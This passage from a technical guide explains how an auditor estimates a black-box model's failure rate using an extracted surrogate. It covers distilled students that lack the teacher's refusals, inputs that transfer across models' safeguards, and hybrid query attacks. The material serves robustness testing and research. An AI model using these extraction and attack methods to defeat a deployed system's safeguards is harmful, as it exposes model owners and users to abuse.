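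The benchmark used six methods to copy a Llama model with 70 billion parameters into one with 8 billion, with 1,000 queries each. Three of them show how far fidelity and ability can diverge:

| Method | What the student learns from | Average accuracy on six tests | Similarity to the teacher's answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| SeqKD | Full answers to a fixed set of queries | 61.10% | 0.337 |
| Model Leeching | Only the answer text extracted from each response | 61.05% | 0.073 |
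| QEDKS | Full answers to templates and follow-up questions | 59.10% | 0.349 |

The first two students did equally well on the tests, but the second wrote answers that hardly resembled the teacher's. More queries did not reliably increase the similarity. When the query budget rose to 10,000, similarity fell sharply for SeqKD and one other method, although their accuracy held up.

Similarity of wording is also the wrong measure for many robustness tests. "I can help you with that" and "I can't help you with that" differ by one word, but only the second is a refusal. A tester interested in refusals should have a human or automated judge decide whether each answer is a refusal, then count how often the surrogate and the target get the same verdict.

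The judge's mistakes become part of the result. If the judge gets 5% of verdicts wrong, independently for each answer, two models that always agree will seem to disagree on 9.5% of prompts. These mistakes distort the measured failure rate most when failures are rare. If a model fails on 1% of prompts, the judge will report failures on about 5.9%, and most of those will be the judge's errors. The tester therefore needs people to check a random sample of the verdicts, including some that the judge marked as harmless.

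#### Students without the teacher's safeguards

OpenAI warns that a student model can learn advanced abilities without inheriting the safeguards that govern how its teacher uses them. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, makes the same point in its *Issue Brief* (2026). OpenAI also studied how much cyber ability students gain from their teacher. Asianet Newsable reports that students trained on the teacher's exact reasoning generally did better on cybersecurity tests than those trained on summaries of it.

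Abilities probably transfer more easily than refusals. Every competent answer contains some information about how to do a task, but a teacher refuses only certain requests, and an ordinary set of queries includes few of them. Some safeguards are also separate from the teacher. OpenAI, for example, runs separate classifiers on inputs and outputs, and a student trained on answers that passed them learns nothing about what they would have blocked. Similarly, the robust classifier's labels on ordinary photographs contained almost no information about its robustness.

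The student may also have refusals of its own, because testers often start from a public chat model that its developer has already trained to refuse some requests, and these refusals may survive the extraction. The tester gets a false alarm if the student complies where the teacher would refuse, and a miss if the student refuses because of its earlier training where the teacher would comply. Without answers from the teacher, she cannot tell which refusals the two models share.

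Researchers have found that inputs that defeat one model's safeguards sometimes defeat another's, but the rate varies so widely that testing the student cannot replace testing the teacher. If a tester tries to improve the student by including among the extraction queries prompts that the teacher should refuse, the teacher's replies to those prompts are already direct evidence about its safeguards, so she doesn't need the student for them.

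## Estimating the target's failure rate from both models

A tester can correct a surrogate's failure rate without knowing why the surrogate and the target disagree. She sends a random sample of the probes to the target, measures how far off the surrogate is on that sample, and assumes it is off by about as much on the rest.

Suppose the auditor crafts a new batch of probes, at a smaller perturbation limit than before, and runs 10,000 of them through her surrogate. It fails on 40%. She runs a separate random sample of 400 from the same batch on both models and gets these counts:

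| | Target fails | Target is correct |
|---|---|---|
| Surrogate fails | 80 | 84 |
| Surrogate is correct | 8 | 228 |

On these 400 probes the target fails 88 times (22%) and the surrogate 164 times (41%), so the surrogate's rate is 19 points too high. Subtracting 19 points from the 40% gives an estimate of 21% for the target.

### The correction and its error

Let s(x) be 1 if the surrogate fails on probe x and 0 if it does not, and let t(x) be the same for the target. With N probes x₁ to x_N run only on the surrogate, and n others u₁ to uₙ run on both, the corrected estimate is

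f̂ = (1/N) Σ s(xⱼ) + (1/n) Σ [t(uᵢ) − s(uᵢ)]

The surrogate's bias cancels, because its failure rate enters once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign. However bad the surrogate is, the estimate is right on average. Its variance is

Var(f̂) = Var(s)/N + Var(t − s)/n

Surrogate probes are free, so N is large and the first term is tiny. The second term depends on how often the models disagree. The difference t − s is −1 on the 84 false alarms, +1 on the 8 misses and 0 otherwise, so its variance is 0.194. The standard error, which is the square root of the whole expression, is 2.3 percentage points. From the target's 400 answers alone, the auditor would have estimated 22% with a standard error of 2.1 points. The correction removes the surrogate's bias, but even with 10,000 surrogate probes the combined estimate is slightly less precise than the one from the target alone.

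She can do better by trusting the surrogate less. Her 400 probes happen to include slightly too many that break the surrogate, 41% instead of 40%. Since the target tends to fail where the surrogate does, they probably include slightly too many that break the target as well, so she should lower the target's 22% a little. The counts also show by how much. The target fails on 49% of the probes that break the surrogate and on 3% of the others, a gap of about 45 points. One extra surrogate failure per hundred probes should therefore bring about 0.45 extra target failures. In general, with a weight λ,

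f̂ = (1/n) Σ t(uᵢ) − λ · [(1/n) Σ s(uᵢ) − (1/N) Σ s(xⱼ)]

Setting λ = 1 gives back the plain correction, and λ = 0 ignores the surrogate. The weight with the smallest variance is

λ = Cov(t, s) / [(1 + n/N) · Var(s)]

which is 0.44 here. (It is a little below 0.45 because the 40% is itself an estimate.)

| Estimate | Failure rate | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| Surrogate alone, on 10,000 probes | 40% | 0.5 points, plus an unknown bias |
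| Target alone, on 400 probes | 22% | 2.1 points |
| Plain correction | 21% | 2.3 points |
| Correction with weight 0.44 | 21.6% | 1.8 points |

The plain correction beats the target's answers alone only when the best weight is above one half. A tester can avoid checking this by always using the weighted version. Calculating the weight from the same 400 answers adds a bias that is negligible at this sample size but might not be with 20 answers.

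In simulation, s is called a *control variate*, a quantity that is correlated with the one of interest and whose average is easy to find. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues introduced the same idea in 2023 as *prediction-powered inference*, for scientists who have a few measured results and many machine predictions. *Local Prediction-Powered Inference* (2024) describes the method as drawing its conclusion from the unlabelled data and then correcting the bias with a "rectifier" estimated on the labelled data. For the auditor, a label is an answer from the target. A later version, PPI++, adds a weight like the 0.44.

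### How much the surrogate contributes

With the best weight and a very large number of surrogate probes, the variance is

Var(f̂) ≈ Var(t)/n · (1 − ρ²)

where ρ is the correlation between the two models' failures. In the example ρ is 0.54, and the 400 answers are worth about 555 without the surrogate. A correlation of 0.3 would make them worth only 440, and 0.9 would make them worth about 2,100.

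A surrogate that breaks too easily is of little use here. In the auditor's first test, the surrogate failed on 89% of the altered photographs, so she learned very little from its failure on any particular one. The correlation was about 0.32. She might do better by replacing the yes-or-no s with a number that varies more, such as the number of attack steps the surrogate withstood or the share of five surrogates that failed. The weighted formula works with any number that she can calculate for every probe without querying the target. A poorly chosen number does almost no harm, because the best weight will be close to zero.

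Even with a good correlation, the gain in precision alone does not justify the queries used for extraction. The auditor used 3,500 queries to train her surrogate, and it improved her estimate as much as 155 extra answers from the target would have. For the surrogate to add as much precision to 400 checks as 3,500 extra answers would, the correlation would have to be about 0.95. The surrogate is worth training because it makes the crafted probes possible.

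### What population the estimate describes

The 21.6% estimate applies to probes made with the same source of photographs, attack, surrogate and perturbation limit. If the auditor switches to a stronger attack and the surrogate's failure rate rises to 60%, she cannot estimate the target's rate by subtracting the old gap of 19 points. The gap will be wider if the new attack exploits weaknesses that only the surrogate has, so she needs a new sample.

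The figure also includes photographs that the target mislabels even before the change. To estimate the transfer rate, she would also have to send the target the 400 originals and keep only those it labels correctly, which would double the number of queries. Both rates are based on only one altered version of each photograph, so neither is the worst-case failure rate.

### Sampling so that misses can show up

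Testing the target only on probes that broke the surrogate can't establish its overall failure rate, even though most of its failures are among them. Suppose the auditor had drawn all 400 checks from the 4,000 such probes among her 10,000. About 49% would have broken the target, and she could have concluded that probes that break both models make up 19.5% of the total. But the target might fail on none of the other 6,000 or on all of them, so its overall failure rate could be anywhere from 19.5% to 79.5%, and more checks of the same kind would not narrow that range.

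She can still favour the probes that broke the surrogate, provided that every other probe has some chance of selection and she corrects for the difference. If πᵢ is the chance that probe i is selected, the estimate is

f̂ = (1/N) Σ t(xᵢ)/πᵢ

where the sum runs over the selected probes only. A probe with a 5% chance of selection counts twenty times if it comes up and not at all otherwise, so on average it counts once. She has to fix the chances before she sees the target's answers.

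With the failure rates in the example, the best split is roughly 260 checks among the 4,000 probes that broke the surrogate and 140 among the 6,000 that did not. Each answer then stands for about 15 probes in the first case and 43 in the second. The standard error falls to 1.5 points, from 1.8 with a plain random sample of the same size. The auditor would not know the right split in advance, but she could estimate it from an initial sample of 50 or 100. (Her first test used a crude form of this method when she sent half of the 800 photographs that had broken the surrogate and all 100 that had not.)

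Pushing this too far makes the estimate unreliable. If she sent only 10 of the probes that the surrogate had withstood, each would stand for 600, and a single miss would add 6 points to the estimate. About 70% of the time she would see no misses, and the usual formula would then give an error of zero for that part of the estimate. If she instead checked 140 and found no misses, she could say with 95% confidence that the target fails on fewer than about 2.1% of those 6,000 probes, which adds at most 1.3 points to the overall rate.

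Researchers are still working on how best to choose the checks. *Pro-Active Inference* (2026) cites recent papers on prediction-powered active testing and on cost-optimal evaluation of AI models.

### Repairing the surrogate with its own mistakes

Each false alarm or miss is also an unusually informative new training example, because it shows where the surrogate is wrong. The tester can add it to the training set with the target's label, retrain the surrogate, craft new probes and check again. This loop is older than research on adversarial examples. Peled, Vardi and Yannakakis proposed it in *Black Box Checking* (1999) for software such as telephone switches, whose buyers want to know whether the system can ever do something forbidden but cannot see its design.

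They treat the system as a machine with a limited number of internal states, in which each input either moves it to another state or has no effect. The tester can reset it and try sequences of inputs. The method goes as follows:

1. Run some sequences on the system and build a small model that reproduces the results.
2. Search the model exhaustively for a sequence that breaks the rule. Software can do this because the model is fully known.
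3. If there is one, run it on the real system. If the system breaks the rule too, the error is confirmed and the test is over. If it does not, the model is wrong, so use the sequence to correct it and return to step 2.
4. If the model never breaks the rule, run further sequences on the system, looking for any difference in behaviour. Use the first difference to correct the model and return to step 2.

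Step 3 catches false alarms, and step 4 is needed because the model can miss errors. A tester who skipped step 4 would pass any system whose model was still too small to contain the error.

Step 4 can end with a guarantee if the tester knows an upper limit on the number of states, but with ten possible inputs, each extra state she has to allow for multiplies the work by about ten. Peled and colleagues give the example of a machine that works like a combination lock, reaching its error only after one exact sequence of inputs. With seven states and ten inputs there are a million possible combinations, and a tester who has not tried them all cannot rule out the error. They also show that for almost all machines with randomly chosen connections, any error turns up quickly.

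Pellen, Rodríguez and colleagues (2026), in *Quick Bug Detection through Black-Box Checking*, tested the method on 77 simulated systems based on real network protocols and industrial controllers. Where a complete model was learnable, checking every intermediate model found violations with 3% of the queries needed to learn the complete model first. On a set of industrial benchmarks where complete models were often out of reach, the method still found 96% of the violations. These results suggest that a surrogate can be very incomplete and still lead to real failures. In an earlier version of the study, *Systematic Evaluation of Black-Box Checking for Fast Bug Detection* (2025), models with 29 states on average were enough to expose five violations in a system with 3,966 states.

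The results may not carry over to neural networks. The simulated systems always gave the same answer to the same sequence, and a wrong connection in a small machine has a definite fix. Retraining a classifier on one false alarm may correct its answer to that probe but also change its answers to thousands of others.

Suya, Chi and colleagues (2019), in *Hybrid Batch Attacks*, found that this kind of repair can help or hurt. They attacked image classifiers by direct search and retrained their surrogates on the images and answers that the search produced. They measured how often new images crafted on the surrogates made the target give a chosen wrong label. For handwritten digits, retraining raised this rate from 60.6% to 74.7% with one search method and 76.9% with another. For the small photographs in CIFAR-10, it lowered the rate from 65.6% to 19.7% and 40.7%, respectively. They are not sure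 why, but suspect that the images from one search are too similar to be good training data. They suggest mixing in ordinary photographs or retraining only some of the surrogates.

Queries near a boundary can be useful for photographs, since the "uncertain examples" that helped Li and colleagues were of this kind. A tester should keep the old surrogate and compare it with the new one on probes that neither was trained on.

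The auditor also needs a fresh random sample for the final estimate. If she retrains her surrogate on the 400 checked probes and it memorises the target's answers, the two models will no longer differ on those probes. The correction will then be zero, even though the surrogate's failure rate on other probes may still be 19 points too high.

### Starting on the surrogate and finishing on the target

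When a probe fails to transfer, the tester can also use it as the starting point for a direct search on the target. *Hybrid Batch Attacks* tested this idea. For each image, the researchers used several surrogates together to craft a change, then sent the changed image to the target. If the attack failed, they altered the image further by direct search, using the scores the target returned for every label and staying within the perturbation limit around the original image.

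| Target | Search method | Queries per success, starting from the original | Queries per success, starting from the surrogates' result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | AutoZOOM | 1,610 | 282 |
| CIFAR-10 | AutoZOOM | 1,203 | 276 |
| ImageNet | NES | 18,797 | 14,430 |

These attacks had to produce one particular wrong label, the one the target rated least likely. Part of the reduction in queries came from images that transferred at once and so needed only one. The failed probes also helped, cutting the search on digits that did not transfer from 3,248 queries per success to 770. On ImageNet, only 3.4% of the images transferred directly. The combined attack succeeded on all or nearly all of the images, depending on the search method, so a tester who relied on transfer alone would have missed almost every failure.

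As with transfer, the surrogate has to suit the target. Against an adversarially trained CIFAR-10 classifier, starting AutoZOOM from points found on ordinary surrogates reduced the number of queries it needed by 3.8%, while using adversarially trained surrogates reduced it by 20.5%. The auditor, who gets only labels, would need a different search method. The researchers expected better starting points to help with such methods too, but did not test this.

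They also saved queries by attacking the easiest images first. They ranked 1,000 photographs mainly by how many steps it took to break the surrogates, then sent the altered versions to the adversarially trained target in that order. Finding ten failures took about 20 queries, compared with about 101 in random order. This order finds failures quickly but greatly overstates the failure rate, since half of the first 20 queries broke a target that withstood about 90% of the full set. The auditor can keep some of the speed and still estimate the rate by selecting photographs at random, with a higher chance for those that broke the surrogate quickly and a low chance for the rest.

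If the tester runs the combined search on randomly chosen photographs, with the same query cap for each, the share on which she makes the target fail is a fair estimate of how often such an attack succeeds. That share is also a lower bound on the worst-case failure rate, and usually a much tighter one than transfer alone gives.

### Counting queries and computation

A combined method can look better than its rivals simply because it has surrogates and they don't. In their 2023 survey, Suya and colleagues re-examined an attack called ODS-RGF, which uses four surrogates to guide its search. Its inventors had compared it with Square Attack, a random search that uses no surrogate, and found that ODS-RGF needed an average of 1,242 queries against Square Attack's 2,317. Suya and colleagues then gave Square Attack the same four surrogates in the simplest way they could think of, by sending the surrogates'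 probes first and running the search only on images whose probes failed to transfer. Square Attack's average fell to 117 queries, and it succeeded on every image.

A fair count includes every query that the auditor's result depends on, including those used to train the surrogate, compare it with the target, choose the attack's settings and make the final checks. If she reported only the last 400, a reader might conclude that her method needed fewer queries than a direct attack with 4,000. An independent surrogate's training data and any pretrained weights are also resources, and another tester may not have them.

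The survey also recommends comparing attacks by running time instead of the number of steps, because the time per step varies widely between attacks. One attack's success rate on the target rose from under 20% to nearly 80% when it ran for longer, and the longer run still took less time than 40 steps of a slower attack. Stopping both after the same number of steps would have greatly understated the faster attack's strength.

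An auditor cannot reliably tell from the surrogate alone when to stop an attack. In the survey's experiments, the attacks fooled the surrogates on every image almost immediately, but success on the target kept rising long afterwards, so a tester who stopped at the first success on her surrogate would have understated the target's failure rate. Waiting until the surrogate's loss levels off is also unreliable. With one adversarially trained target, success peaked after about ten steps and then fell while the surrogate's loss kept rising. The auditor can choose the number of steps by sending the target, say, the 10-step, 40-step and 100-step versions of 50 photographs that she does not use again. This takes 150 queries, which she should include in her total.

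### What a report should state

A model's measured robustness can change a lot with the attack and the perturbation limit, as *Quantifying the Risk of Transferred Black Box Attacks* notes, so a failure rate without these details is close to meaningless. The auditor's report on the worked example might contain the following:

| What to state | The auditor's entry |
|---|---|
| Target | Version and dates of all queries; labels only; whether the service filters inputs or alters answers; how often repeated queries got the same answer |
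| Surrogate | Extracted; its design, pretraining and training method; whether it had adversarial training; fidelity of 92% on 1,000 ordinary photographs |
| Probes | Source of the photographs; attack, perturbation limit, number of steps and stopping rule; one altered version per photograph |
| Meaning of failure | A wrong label for the altered photograph, including photographs that the target mislabels unaltered; how many altered photographs people could still recognise |
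| Choice of checks | 400 at random from the same batch, none used to train the surrogate or tune the attack |
| Cost | 3,500 queries for training, 1,000 for comparison, 500 for the earlier test, 150 for choosing the stopping point and 400 for the final check; hours of computation |
| Raw counts | Both models failed on 80, only the surrogate on 84, only the target on 8, neither on 228 |
| Result | 21.6%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 18% to 25%; 22% from the target's answers alone |

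The raw counts matter most, because anyone who has them and the surrogate's overall failure rate can recalculate the result and see how much it depends on the surrogate. If the auditor selected probes with unequal probabilities, she also has to report those probabilities and give separate counts for each group of probes.

She should list the 88 confirmed failures separately, because the owner can reproduce each one on the target. Any failures she found by searching the easiest photographs belong in the same list but should not count toward the rate. She should write beside the 21.6% that it applies to this kind of probe, and that other changes within the same limit may make the target fail on photographs where hers did not.
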